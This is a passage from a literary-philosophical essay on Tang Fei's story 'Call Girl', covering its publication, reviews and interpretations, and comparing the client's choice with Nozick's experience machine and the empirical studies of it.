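# Tang Fei's "Call Girl" and the sale of experiences

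## The story and what Xiaoyi sells

"Call Girl" is a short story by the Chinese writer Tang Fei. Ken Liu's English translation appeared in June 2013 in Apex Magazine, an American online magazine of fantasy and science fiction. The main character, Xiaoyi, is a fifteen-year-old schoolgirl who goes off in cars with older men and comes home with money. The men pay her for stories, though she appears at first to be a prostitute. The stories come to her in the shape of dogs when she blows a whistle. A buyer seems able to keep a story like an animal or walk around in it like a place.

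The plot of "Call Girl" is slight, but it centers on somebody paying to have an experience, a transaction that has long interested philosophers. The story can be read as a parable about what such a buyer really gets, and about whether it matters that the experience was for sale at all and that a child sold it. The best-known thought experiment in this area is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experiences they choose while they float in a tank. The comparison is an outside interpretation, since nobody has shown that Tang Fei had Nozick in mind.

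### Author, translator and publication

Tang Fei (糖匪, the characters for "sugar" and "bandit") is the pen name of Wang Jing, who was born in Shanghai in 1983 and lives in Beijing. She had a career writing in Chinese before English readers heard of her. Paper Republic's *Tang Fei 糖匪*, an author page on a site about Chinese writing in translation, lists magazines such as *Science Fiction World* and *Jiuzhou Fantasy*, where she published under various other names. She wrote fantasy, science fiction, fairy tales and wuxia, the Chinese genre of martial-arts adventure, and preferred work that crosses genres. "Call Girl" does this by putting a magic whistle and a universal database in the same scene.

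She is also a critic, with essays in the newspaper *The Economic Observer*. According to SF Encyclopedia's entry *Tang Fei*, this work gives her "a cynical sense of distance" from her own fiction. Her work also includes poetry, installation art, photography, a story collection and a novel, according to a later biographical note, SmokeLong Quarterly's *Tang Fei*.

Ken Liu, her translator, was born in Lanzhou in 1976 and works in the United States. *Paper Animals*, his interview with the literary scholar Jing Tsu, introduces him as a lawyer and programmer as well as a writer. His story "The Paper Menagerie" was the first work of fiction to win the Nebula, the Hugo and the World Fantasy Award. He later became widely known for his English translation of Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. He began translating as a favour to a friend, according to Kidd's *How novelist Ken Liu is bringing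 Chinese sci-fi to the Western world*.

Introducing issue 49, the editor of Apex Magazine wrote that "Call Girl" had won an online science fiction and fantasy contest in China and was now appearing in English for the first time. It was also the first of Tang Fei's works to appear in English, according to Apex Book Company's *Tang Fei*. But Worlds Without End's *Call Girl*, a page in a reader-maintained database, dates the Chinese text's publication to August 2014, fourteen months after the translation. The two accounts are compatible, because a Chinese text must have existed for the contest and for Liu to translate, but it reached print after the English one.

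Rich Horton then chose the story for *The Year's Best Science Fiction & Fantasy 2014*. In 2016 Liu included it in *Invisible Planets*, his anthology of Chinese science fiction in translation, which has three essays and thirteen stories by seven writers. It is Tang Fei's only story in the book. She also included it in *A Collection of Tangfei's SF* (2017), a volume of five stories in English that she seems to have published herself.

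*Invisible Planets* (García Arranz, 2022), a short guide to the anthology of the same name, quotes a line from the book in which Liu describes Tang Fei's style as "surreal imagery and metaphor-driven logic". The rules of Xiaoyi's trade follow that kind of logic, unlike the rules of a machine in a more conventional science fiction story, and a reader who wants a specification will have to piece one together from images.

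### The two titles

The Chinese title, *Huangse gushi* (黄色故事), literally means "yellow story". Yellow is associated with pornography in Chinese, as blue is in English, so the phrase means roughly "a dirty story". In English, a call girl is a prostitute who takes appointments, usually by telephone. According to SF Encyclopedia, Tang Fei's titles are often deliberately misleading, and she approves the further twists they acquire in English.

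Both titles suggest a story about sex for sale, and the opening does not correct that impression. According to the encyclopedia, the story seems for some pages to be a drab tale of "compensated dating", in which older men give schoolgirls money or presents for their company and often for sex. A reviewer in the magazine That's objected that the story "oddly sexualizes" its school-age heroine.

Both titles are also accurate, though readers can see this only afterwards. *Gushi* means "story", and Xiaoyi sells stories, so the Chinese title names her merchandise from the start and only its adjective is false. The English title refers instead to her method, through a pun that the Chinese title lacks. Xiaoyi is a girl who calls, since she blows the whistle and the stories come.

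### What happens

The story opens in the morning, as light comes in at a window and the night's shadow draws back like a tide. Most of what reviewers report about Xiaoyi's home and school comes from Tilton (2013), *Lois Tilton reviews Short Fiction, early June*. The flat is shabby, with leaking pipes and peeling wallpaper. Xiaoyi's mother looks away as she takes money from her, as if ashamed, and Tilton wonders whether the mother too has drawn the wrong conclusion about where the money comes from.

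Xiaoyi has no friends at school, where the other students whisper about her and the men who collect her. Nicoll (2016) observes in *Stars when you shine, you know how I feel* that the students can only speculate about what she offers, and that her services must be unusual to attract so many clients. Nicoll calls them "unconventional" but adds that this does not mean "unsavoury".

After school, Xiaoyi leaves in an older man's car and later comes back with a lot of money. The cars are beat-up, and no reviewer describes the clients as wealthy. They may want what she sells badly enough to pay more than they can comfortably afford, or the setting may be makeshift because she is a child. Tilton leans towards the second explanation, though only as a question, and pictures an older Xiaoyi receiving the same customers in a sleek office with a receptionist. Tilton is also puzzled that a girl who earns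 so much lives where the pipes leak. The review doesn't explain this, and Tang Fei may not either.

The central scene is a meeting with one client. In Stephanie Chan's account in Strange Horizons, Xiaoyi transports him to a metaphysical space and summons stories in the shape of dogs. He finds himself holding a puppy, which sucks on his finger, and he asks how she did it. She shows him the pendant around her neck, which he recognises as a dog whistle, and tells him that nobody else can work it. Then she explains the business: "When stories hear my call, they come, and then people take them away."

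The client also sees a sea. In a passage that García Arranz quotes, a speaker who is evidently Xiaoyi tells him that the dog is only a shape, and that "here" he sees the stories in their native state. She immediately adds that this is not exactly right, because the stories are fundamentally data and the sea in front of him is a projection of that data. The contrast between the dog and what he sees "here" suggests that he meets the puppy before he sees the sea.

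The client takes a step forward, and the sea and sky tremble, along with everything in them. If a bird someday dives towards the surface, he will feel its excitement and joy through the water. Tilton quotes these lines as a sample of the prose, and they are also some of the best evidence of what a client is paying for.

What this particular man takes home is less clear. Xiaoyi's sentence about people taking stories away shows the general practice, and Blough, in *Apex Magazine #49, June 2013*, likewise describes buyers purchasing dogs from her. But Blough describes no individual sale, Chan's account stops at the puppy and the whistle, and no reviewer reveals the ending.

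The work appears to tire Xiaoyi. Tilton finds only one hint of this, when Xiaoyi's shadow stretches out behind her and she walks with effort. Tilton cannot tell whether this happens after every sale. The shadow is probably significant, because the story's first sentence has shadow withdrawing from Xiaoyi as the day begins.

### What exactly changes hands

"Stories" is a strange word for what Xiaoyi sells, because nobody tells a story in the scenes that reviewers quote. Her client is holding a puppy when he asks his question, not listening to a tale. Yet García Arranz writes of stories told by Xiaoyi, and SF Encyclopedia compares her to Scheherazade, the narrator of the *Thousand and One Nights*, who keeps a king listening night after night.

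Blough comes closer in writing that Xiaoyi does not write stories for people but actually creates them. Even "creates" is too strong, though, if Xiaoyi's own explanation is true. The stories hear her and come, so they must exist before she calls, and only she can fetch them. This makes her something like a trapper or a medium. A customer can leave with a dog, but the whistle would be useless to him, so he has to come back to her if he wants another story.

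In Liu's translation, Tang Fei calls the place Xiaoyi's stories come from "the ultimate database". Chan describes her as communing with "the source code of the universe", which appears to her as stories. The passage about the sea partly supports Chan's description, because it includes zeros and ones and treats them as fundamental. But source code is the instructions a program runs from, so someone who had the universe's source code might learn how everything works, or even change it. A database is a store of records, and taking an item from it gives a person some content but no power over the rest. The story's own word seems more accurate, since nothing in the quoted scenes gives a client the kind of power that source code might.

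The same passage complicates the idea that the client buys an illusion. Xiaoyi (if she is the speaker) calls the sea an illusion, but in this story the data are fundamental and the sea is how they look to a visitor. In most stories about virtual worlds, calling the sea an illusion would mean that it was mere data and that the real world lay outside. Here the sea is illusory in roughly the way a picture on a screen is. It is not what it appears to be, but it depends on something behind it.

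If the database underlies the whole universe, as Chan's phrase supposes, then the client's car and the street where he parked it are projections too, and the sea is as real as they are. The quoted lines allow this bolder reading but don't require it, since "ultimate" could just describe a very large store of stories.

Tilton calls the goods "interactive experiences". The word "interactive" fits because the whole scene responds when the man moves. The bird goes beyond the word's usual meaning, because the man will feel another creature's joy through the water, as though the sea had become part of his body. The dive has not happened yet but may happen "someday", which makes the scene sound more like a place that carries on than a performance with a fixed running time.

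An experience is something a person undergoes, so the word "experiences" fits the sea better than the puppy that sucks on a finger, which a person can own, feed and grow fond of. The editor at Apex Magazine had things like the puppy in mind when introducing the stories as ones "that come to life".

Blough describes the buyers as getting a story "that they live with or perhaps in", and it is not clear which. The ambiguity comes from the text itself, which includes both a dog that one lives with and a sea that one stands in.

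Xiaoyi apparently gives the client an explanation that partly connects the dogs and the sea. The stories take the shape of dogs "to make them easier to call and to be accepted", whereas the data behind the sea are "too big to be compressed" into anything so small. In computing, compression means packing data into a smaller space, usually so that someone can store or send them and unpack them later. On this model, a dog is a story made small enough to carry, and the sea is what stories look like unpacked. A buyer would then keep the dog until it opened into a story he could live in.

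That solution may be tidier than the story. No reviewer mentions a scene in which a dog opens up in somebody's home. The sea also doesn't fit into a dog, so the client on the shore may be looking at something outside the ordinary stock. Xiaoyi tells him he may still call it a dog if he likes, which does little to explain what he sees. The quoted passages do establish that he pays money for a story that already existed and that only she could bring him. They also show that a story can come to him as a living animal, or as surroundings that respond to his movements and let him feel what other creatures feel.

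The comparisons to data and to a puppy leave open whether a sale uses the story up. Data can be copied without loss, so Xiaoyi could in principle sell the same story to every client, but a puppy can't be copied. She says that people take the stories away, which suggests that a story sold to one client is no longer there for the next. If so, buying from her is more like adopting an animal than buying a cinema ticket, since the client goes home with something he will have to look after.

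## How readers have interpreted the sale

Tang Fei follows only one client through a whole sale, and he never goes home. *Láthatatlan bolygók* (Liu, 2018), the Hungarian edition of *Invisible Planets*, prints the story in full, which answers several questions that the English reviews leave open. The client is a rich man who is used to a Cadillac. He arrives in a cramped Daihatsu, with a uniformed chauffeur, only because Xiaoyi's website tells buyers to come in a battered car and bring enough money. The website also warns that nobody may come to her twice.

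Xiaoyi offers him the puppy and he asks to see others. More than twenty dogs later, she takes him to a windswept plain, where an enormous hound lies near a shaman and some funeral fires. He turns it down too. Finally she takes him to the bottom of the sea and tells him that this is her last story and that he can't take it with him. He says he won't leave, then. At six in the evening Xiaoyi gets out of the car into the rush-hour crowd, and Tang Fei doesn't mention him again.

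Buyers can carry a small story away but have to enter a large one, which answers Blough's question about whether they live with their stories or in them. The meaning of the sale is less clear, and readers have looked for it in Xiaoyi's craft, in her work's effect on her, and in the man's appetite.

### The storyteller's trade

SF Encyclopedia treats the story as being about authorship. Its entry on Tang Fei calls "Call Girl" a mood piece that turns the storyteller's profession into "an allegorical whoring of dreams", with Xiaoyi as a modern Scheherazade. The entry carries the signature JonC, which SF Encyclopedia's *Contributors* assigns to Jonathan Clements. (John Clute, a more famous contributor with similar initials, signs as JC.)

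The scenes in the car give this reading a good deal of support. The client behaves like a jaded reader. When Xiaoyi proposes a nice story, he complains that he has heard such stories before and found them thin and sticky with tears. She stares at him and answers that stories are not thin. Tang Fei has been both an author and a reviewer, and the exchange resembles one the two might have.

Tang Fei has also described her own writing in terms that would suit Xiaoyi. In *Smoke & Mirrors*, an interview for SmokeLong Quarterly (Huang, 2019), she was asked about "Panda Breeder", a very short story about a keeper who kills a panda. She replied that, like her other works, it was already whole when it appeared. In the Chinese text she adds that her body's role was then to write it down, where the published English has "my job". Xiaoyi's stories also exist before she calls them, and her body fetches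 them. A thin, dry whistling comes out of her chest just before the sea appears.

Tang Fei also seems uneasy about the market. She told Huang that she writes flash fiction for the sake of writing, without aiming for publication. In *An Interview with Tang Fei on her Short Story, A Universal Elegy*, she tells Hu that she is shy about her work and that it was her husband who sent that story to publishers. None of this concerns "Call Girl" directly. She also told Hu that she doesn't structure a story for a particular purpose and writes it as it grows in her mind. This makes a carefully planned allegory less likely, though the story could still be about storytelling without her having planned it that way.

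The comparison with Scheherazade is weaker than it looks. Scheherazade must keep her one listener wanting another night, because he will kill her if he loses interest. Xiaoyi has many clients and forbids all of them to return, so she has no reason to leave a tale unfinished. The listener also disappears at the end, rather than the storyteller.

In a 2017 review of the anthology for the British magazine Interzone, Jack Deighton likened the narrator of another story, Hao Jingfang's "Invisible Planets", to Scheherazade "without the jeopardy". The comparison seems to fit that narrator, who describes one fantastical world after another, better than it fits Xiaoyi. In Deighton's account, Xiaoyi sells stories connected with her ability to manipulate space and time.

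"Whoring" also implies that the sale degrades the thing sold, but it is hard to see how Xiaoyi could degrade the sea. She tells the client that it is very old and too strong for her to summon; only the sea can call her. If the trade degrades anything, it is more likely to be Xiaoyi herself.

### The cost to Xiaoyi

Tilton comes closest to reading the story this way, though mostly by asking questions. Tilton writes that the cost "can be high for both parties", then asks whether Xiaoyi will eventually be unable to bear the burden and have to give up her trade.

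Tilton noticed the long shadow, but the full text has other signs of strain. As soon as the client says he already has everything, Xiaoyi thinks he will wear her out, and she shuts her eyes to save her strength. By the time the car is full of dogs, she is tired and cold, and the feeling sticks to her like wet clothes. He offers her a break but urges her with his eyes to go faster. On the plain, he guesses that the hound's price is not only money, and her throat tightens before she nods. Under the sea, she sips the water, and it makes her thirstier.

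The work also starts before she meets him. She is fifteen, but that morning she has to look gravely into the mirror until her face settles into the smile of a fifteen-year-old.

The scene with Xiaoyi's mother is sadder than Tilton's summary suggests. After breakfast Xiaoyi leaves a bundle of money on the table. Her mother pretends not to notice and turns to the sink, where the running tap drowns out her daughter's footsteps. She doesn't ask where the money came from or refuse it. Once the door has closed, Xiaoyi's knees are trembling and she reaches for the whistle.

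It is still unclear why the flat stays shabby. The family has enough to eat, with soy milk, eggs, fried buns and porridge for breakfast. But the damp patch on the wall keeps growing, and the rose-patterned wallpaper has now come away in a fourth place. Xiaoyi thinks of this as a house full of opening flowers. The leak may have less to do with the family's budget than with the other water in the story, from the shadow that ebbs like a tide in the first sentence to the sea that afternoon. If so, Tilton's question has no financial answer, even for readers who want the story to be about child labour.

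The best support for this reading is the narrator's remark that the clients are always cordial and treat Xiaoyi like a pet, with adoration and contempt. Her merchandise comes in the form of dogs, so the comparison puts her in the same class as her goods. Tang Fei told Hu that when she wrote another story, "A Universal Elegy", she was troubled by how a person could be exploited and used. She imagined a night bus on which all the other passengers were amputated body parts, each with its useful function. Xiaoyi's clients have much the same interest in what she can do for them.

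Xiaoyi, however, has a surprising amount of control. She charges by the hour, chooses the car and limits every client to one visit. When the man asks what became of the others she brought to the sea, she only smiles. A reader who saw only that exchange would think he was the one in danger.

The ending is ambiguous. Xiaoyi touches the whistle and thinks that they, presumably the stories, exist and always have. She is not alone at all, and she doesn't cry. This could be real comfort, and some evidence that the trade gives her something besides money. It could also be what a lonely child tells herself on the way home, since mentioning that she doesn't cry suggests she might have.

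### The man who has everything

In a short guide, García Arranz emphasizes buying, interpreting the stories Xiaoyi sells as a metaphor for "today's culture of consumption and immediate gratification". The discussion ends with the question "How hard to satisfy can someone be?" and doesn't develop the interpretation further, so a fuller case for "Call Girl" as a parable about buying experiences has to come from the text.

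The client has been bored for some time with private clubs, bespoke services and the other amusements of the elite. Asked what he wants, he says that he has everything, then asks for something he has never had or experienced. The website has promised him special, expensive stories and no empty substitutes. He looks through the dogs like a shopper who keeps asking to see more.

"Consumption" describes him well, but "immediate gratification" does not, because he was already holding the puppy and could have had it immediately. He passes over everything that would be easy to take home and finally wants something that can't belong to him. Xiaoyi has told him that it costs more than he could imagine, and he says he knows. To have the sea, he has to give up whatever he would have gone back to, including the rest of his money. This could be where endless appetite leads, or it could be the moment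 when he stops behaving like a consumer, because he has found something he wants more than the next thing. Tang Fei adds that the ancient spring will run dry one day, though for him it is eternity.

Comparison with "Panda Breeder" suggests a slightly different reading of the client's choice. In that story, the keeper kills the animal to find out whether a dog's soul is hidden inside it. When Huang asked about its allegorical meaning, Tang Fei answered, "Domestication versus free will." In "Call Girl", stories take the shape of dogs so that they are easier to call and to accept, which fairly describes domestication. The goods become less tame as the sale goes on. The puppy licks the client's finger, the hound ignores him, and the sea will not come to anyone. On this reading, he is tired of experiences shaped to please him. The comparison is only suggestive, since Tang Fei was not asked about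 "Call Girl", the earlier story.

In the introduction to the anthology, Liu asks Western readers to resist treating Chinese science fiction as coded comment on Chinese politics, and points out that its writers care about humanity as a whole. Reading "Call Girl" as a story about consumption is consistent with this advice, since rich men with nothing left to want exist outside China too.

The main difficulty in judging whether the man chose well is that Tang Fei tells us so little about him. A parable can work with such a thin character, but readers who want to judge his choice have to imagine most of his life. He has no name, and he appears in only four of the story's seven numbered parts. We don't learn whether anyone is waiting for him, or whether he is still content an hour later. We last see him smiling, after a shoal of orange fish has passed between him and Xiaoyi.

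### Vagueness and the sexualised heroine

Some reviewers thought the story offered too little. Blough liked the idea and found the story line very unusual, but judged the prose "too ephemeral, too light" to make it memorable. Jana, one of three reviewers who covered the anthology for the site Fantasy Literature, enjoyed the twists but wanted to know more about how the whistle and the stories work. Tilton, however, praised Liu's choice of story and his handling of the prose.

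Tang Fei told Hu that she only raises questions in her stories and finds offering opinions too great a burden. This explains why nobody in "Call Girl" states a moral, but it doesn't answer Blough's complaint, which is about whether the prose holds a reader's attention.

The reviewer for *That's* raised a more serious objection, complaining that the women in *Invisible Planets* tend to be either pale, doe-eyed girls doomed to a poignant end or unattainable ideals. "Call Girl" was the one exception, but the reviewer objected to its sexualised heroine instead.

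One reply is that the story deliberately misleads readers into this discomfort. They assume what Xiaoyi's classmates assume, then learn they were wrong when the puppy arrives. Liu, who also interviewed Tang Fei for the magazine Clarkesworld in 2015, offers some support for this reading. He writes in his anthology note on her that she doesn't hesitate to mislead the reader when it serves the story. Jana likewise called the title and set-up misleading "in a good way".

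The timing of the innuendo supports the reply, since nearly all of it comes before the first dog appears. In the car, Xiaoyi and the client discuss what he wants in words that would suit either trade, and that kind of talk stops once the real merchandise appears. Her flirting makes sense as a sales manner that she puts on, like the smile in the mirror.

I think the trap explains the misleading conversation in the car, but *That's* has a fair complaint about other passages. The story opens with Xiaoyi undressed and alone in the morning light, and the narration later remarks on her body and clothes at school. No client is present in these passages, so the narrator is the one looking at her. The dialogue in the car would have misled readers without them.

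The trap may also work too well. Readers relieved that Xiaoyi is selling only stories may overlook that a grown man has still paid a tired child to exhaust herself for his pleasure. Nicoll's assurance that her services are not "unsavoury" reflects that relief. Tilton knew what Xiaoyi was really selling and still felt "a sense of wrongness" about the scenario.

How much that wrongness matters depends on whether the story is mainly about the product, the buyer or the seller. Clements concentrates on the product, the dreams that somebody has put up for sale. García Arranz gives most importance to the buyer and treats Xiaoyi almost as a shop, while Tilton concentrates on Xiaoyi herself. The story's structure supports Tilton's reading, because Xiaoyi is there before the client arrives and after he has gone, but the client makes the only irreversible decision. When he announces that he is staying,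 Xiaoyi bites her lip, waits a long time and silently mouths a single word, which Tang Fei doesn't reveal.

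## What the buyer gets: the experience machine and its tests

The client who stays under the sea gives up the rest of his life for an experience. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether anyone should accept such a trade, and most of the argument goes back to Nozick's experience machine.

### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. Customers choose from a large library of experiences that businesses have compiled by researching other people's lives. Every two years they come out of the tank for a few minutes or hours to choose their experiences for the next two years. Inside the tank, they believe it is all really happening.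 Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out for their sake. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

Nozick expects readers to refuse, and he gives three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", and there is no fact about whether he is brave or kind. Third, the machine confines its users to a world made by people, and many people want to stay open to contact with something deeper. Nozick thinks this last reason explains why people argue so intensely about psychoactive drugs, which some see as small experience machines and others as a way into a deeper reality.

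Nozick then tries to improve the machine. A transformation machine would turn us into whatever sort of person we wanted to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result we would have produced ourselves. He still finds these machines disturbing, because they would live our lives for us.

The usual target of the thought experiment is hedonism about well-being, the view that how well a life goes depends only on the pleasure and pain in it. Nozick doesn't number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

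1. If hedonism is true, a life with more pleasure and less pain is always better for the person living it.
2. A life in the machine would have more pleasure and less pain than an ordinary life.
3. Most people, thinking only of their own good, would refuse to plug in.
4. The best explanation of their refusal is that a life in the machine would be worse for them.
5. So hedonism is false.

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Lorenzo Buscicchi points out that the argument would be invalid without its fourth premise. Most people value wealth, for example, but it doesn't follow that everyone should. The fourth premise makes the argument an inference to the best explanation, so a critic can defeat the argument by finding a better explanation.

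Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), where he wrote, in a passage many summaries leave out, that a connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. On this view, our reluctance to plug in is only evidence of what is valuable, and hedonists can dispute whether that evidence is reliable.

### What the hedonists reply

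Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, which is close to a definition. Ben Bramble disputed the second in 2016, arguing that a machine could not supply the full pleasures of love and friendship. He also worried that wiping a user's memory might replace her with someone else, so that plugging in would kill her. Christopher Belshaw had similarly argued that an ordinary person would find it odd to suddenly write as well as Proust, so the machine would have to alter her mind drastically to make the experience convincing.

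Buscicchi answers that Nozick stipulates that the machine works and that the user remains the same person. This is a fair reply to the complaint about friendship. It is less convincing against Belshaw, because it doesn't explain how such a thorough change could leave the same person to enjoy the result.

Matthew Silverstein's "In Defense of Happiness" (2000) makes a more ambitious reply, aimed at the fourth premise. Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. People who care about real friends and real achievements generally have happier lives than people who chase good feelings directly, so a hedonist should expect us to grow attached to real things. We still have that attachment when somebody offers us the machine, so we refuse. The refusal is evidence of how strong the desire is, and hedonism can explain why we have it.

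Buscicchi objects that people who refuse the machine are choosing less pleasure, so they are a counterexample to the idea that pleasure alone motivates us. But Silverstein's claim is most plausible as a claim about where desires come from, and a desire that usually leads to pleasure can fail to do so in a very unusual case. The harder problem is that nearly any desire might have started this way. If that origin discredits the desire for reality as evidence of what is good, it is unclear why our desire for pleasure should be better evidence.

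### Asking people who are already inside

Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer one's present situation because it is the present one, offers a simpler explanation of the refusal to plug in. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested asking people instead whether they would leave a machine they were already in. Anyone who refuses to plug in because reality matters to them should also want to leave.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested the experience machine thought experiment on students. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, participants imagined learning that there had been a mix-up and their whole lives had been a computer program. A blog post, *a response to experience machine* (2022), quotes part of the scenario: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was. We apologize." Those who chose to stay would lose all memory of the conversation.

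De Brigard used several versions, with 24 students for each. When real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay in the machine, compared with half when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Students also split roughly evenly when they were told nothing about the life outside.

Buscicchi reports that the share choosing reality "dropped significantly to 13%", but this figure comes from the prison version, and a bias isn't needed to explain why people would prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The Monaco result is more interesting, because the real life was so attractive that a strong preference for reality should have led more than half of the students to choose it. De Brigard didn't ask his students Nozick's original question, though, so his study has no direct baseline.

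Reversing the scenario also reverses the bias, because the machine is now the status quo. In 2011, Basil Smith raised another reason to stay plugged in. Someone who unplugs loses everybody she has ever known, and her reluctance to do that could be loyalty, even if the people turn out to be simulated.

In a 2014 paper, Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good. Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that about 55% of 82 participants said the machine would be best for Boris. Only 16% of another 79 would plug into Nozick's original machine.

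That is a gap of about 40 percentage points, but status quo bias may account for fairly little of it. The slides for a later talk (Weijers 2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*) divide the gap into three steps. Removing irrelevant details from the scenario added 16 points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality added the last 12. Only the last step deals specifically with the status quo, though choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias.

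The irrelevant details clearly mattered. In the 2014 study, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine seemed to reject part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others cited responsibilities to other people, which are a good moral reason for staying out but don't show which life would be better for them. Philosophers aren't much better at setting such details aside. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found them only slightly more consistent than laypeople across different versions of the machine, and one philosopher refused because his girlfriend would be sad.

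### Friends, pills and pure pleasure

Weijers's 2018 talk also reported new studies that tested Smith's point about relationships on American online workers. The machine offered vastly more enjoyable experiences, free of illness and disability, with improved versions of the user's favourite people. Of 140 participants, 42% said that accepting a permanent place would be best for them. The figure was 68% among another 101, who read that their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach whether or not the participant accepted.

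Weijers concludes that reality isn't worth much without family, and presents the results as a problem for people who use the machine to argue against hedonism. The comparison between the two groups can also support Nozick. Both groups would have enjoyed the same simulated company, but people were more willing to enter if their real friends were no longer outside. That suggests many of them cared about being with the actual people, which is hard for a hedonist to explain if the copies are just as enjoyable. Some participants may have been thinking about their duties, even though the question told them to ignore the effect on others.

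Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill in a 2018 study, and the share of people willing to accept rose from 29% to 53%. A pill is more familiar than a tank, which may have reassured people. It also leaves the user in the real world and changes only how she feels about it, so it avoids much of what Nozick objected to. The rise is therefore weak evidence that people don't care about reality.

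Removing reality from the experience altogether had the opposite effect. In 2021 K. Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being was plugged into a machine that gave constant, heroin-like pleasure but no virtual world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should try to bring about. Some of the others may have found it boring or disgusting, which would mean they weren't really imagining bliss.

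Later experimenters have mostly changed the question instead of repeating De Brigard's study with more people, and answers vary greatly with the wording. De Brigard goes further in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). He argues that risk aversion, as well as status quo bias, may affect people's answers, and points to users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning there.

The evidence undermines the old confidence that nearly everyone would refuse the machine because they value reality, but it doesn't show that people value only pleasure. Rowland points out that someone could think contact with reality is good for us and still advise Boris to choose the machine because it offers so much more enjoyment. De Brigard's students fit this description, since far more of them chose reality when it meant life in Monaco than when it meant prison.

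### Two lives that feel the same

If people are weighing pleasure against reality, holding the pleasure fixed is one way to test whether reality counts at all. Roger Crisp did this in 2006 by describing two lives that feel exactly alike. One person writes a great novel and makes important discoveries, and the other has the same experiences in a machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good.

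Eden Lin's "How to Use the Experience Machine" (2016) defends the version of the thought experiment that compares two lives that feel the same, one real and one in the machine. Readers don't have to decide whether to plug in, so neither life is the status quo. If the real life still seems better, the reason can't be how it feels.

Rowland tested a version of this by changing the story of Boris so that he would be equally happy either way. Of 81 participants, 73 said he should choose the real life. Buscicchi considers the study badly flawed because it had no option for people who thought the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked participants to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

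Buscicchi's other, stronger objection is that even someone almost certain that hedonism is true should choose reality if they lose nothing by it, in case hedonism is false. This applies to Rowland's survey, where people had to choose for Boris, but less clearly to Lin's question, which is about which life is better. However, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgements affect answers to Lin's question too, since a real novelist or scientist does other people some good.

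Even if Lin is right, the comparison shows only that reality is worth something. It doesn't show how much pleasure a person should give up for it, which is what most buyers would have to decide.

### Whether a virtual world is an illusion

All of this assumes that life in the machine is unreal. In 1989 Nozick noted that someone might ask whether the machine's experiences "constitute a real world", but he set the question aside as one for metaphysics. The philosopher David Chalmers takes it up in *Reality+* (2022), arguing that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of bits in a computer and able to affect one another and us. A visitor who knows that a virtual tree isn't a wooden one is under no illusion. Chalmers concludes that life in a virtual world can in principle be as meaningful as life outside it.

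He isn't defending Nozick's machine as Nozick described it. Church Life Journal's *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded* quotes him as saying that in ordinary virtual reality "you make real choices rather than simply living out a script." Users can also meet each other there. Nozick was writing before video games were common, so a library of experiences chosen in advance may have seemed the natural design.

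Chalmers has a good answer to the objection that nothing in a virtual world is real, but it is less clear that he has shown virtual things to be as valuable as the things they resemble. A simulated friend could be a real piece of software and still not care about anybody. A friend who is another human user doesn't have this problem, so the value of a virtual world depends a lot on who else is in it.

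### The client as a customer of the machine

Xiaoyi's client knows more about what he is buying than Nozick's customers do. Nozick has them forget that they are in a tank so that the knowledge won't spoil their pleasure. As far as the story shows, the client still knows that he has paid a girl for a story, and she has explained to him that the sea is a projection of data. If he is enjoying himself at the end, his enjoyment doesn't depend on mistaking the sea for something else, so Nozick's objection to living in a delusion doesn't apply to him.

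Nozick's worry about a man-made world doesn't apply easily either. Xiaoyi didn't make the sea and can't summon it. If her database underlies the whole universe, the client has come closer to the deeper reality that Nozick wanted people to stay open to, much as some drug users believe they have. Chalmers would add that being made of data doesn't make the sea less real. The client could therefore use one of Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine as a reason to stay.

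He doesn't return to his life, however, and he intends to stay for good, which makes Nozick's objections much stronger. In 1989 Nozick said he had no quarrel with temporary use, which might be pleasant in limited doses. A client who spent an hour by the sea and went home would have done nothing that Nozick warned against. Tang's client can still act, in a sense, since the water and sky tremble when he takes a step. But the story gives him nothing to do at the bottom of the sea except look and feel, and it is hard to see how he could go on being generous or brave there.

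Status quo bias can't explain the buyer's decision, because he is giving up the status quo. He also resembles the millionaire in De Brigard's Monaco version, except that he has already lived the enviable real life and found it boring. A hedonist could say that he chose sensibly if the sea goes on pleasing him, though he has experienced it for only one afternoon.

Nozick found it distressing that people in the machine would each be alone in an illusion. The client has company for part of the afternoon, because Xiaoyi sits in the same water and sees the same fish, but then she gets out of the car. If the bird ever dives, it may let him feel a joy that isn't his own, which would be real contact with another creature if the bird has a mind. Xiaoyi has brought other clients to the sea, but he doesn't meet them. Unless they are there, Nozick's complaint about loneliness applies to him from six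 o'clock onwards, and the people in Weijers's experiments who wanted to stay near their real friends would have understood it.

He also keeps nothing afterwards, since the sea is the one story he can't take with him. Nozick allowed that time in the machine might teach people something or change them in ways that helped them later, but the client has no later life in which to benefit. A buyer who took the puppy home would be much better off, because looking after a dog is something a person does, and doing it well might make him kinder. If the puppy is as alive as it seems, none of Nozick's three reasons counts against buying it.

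## What the seller gives: arguments over putting experiences on sale

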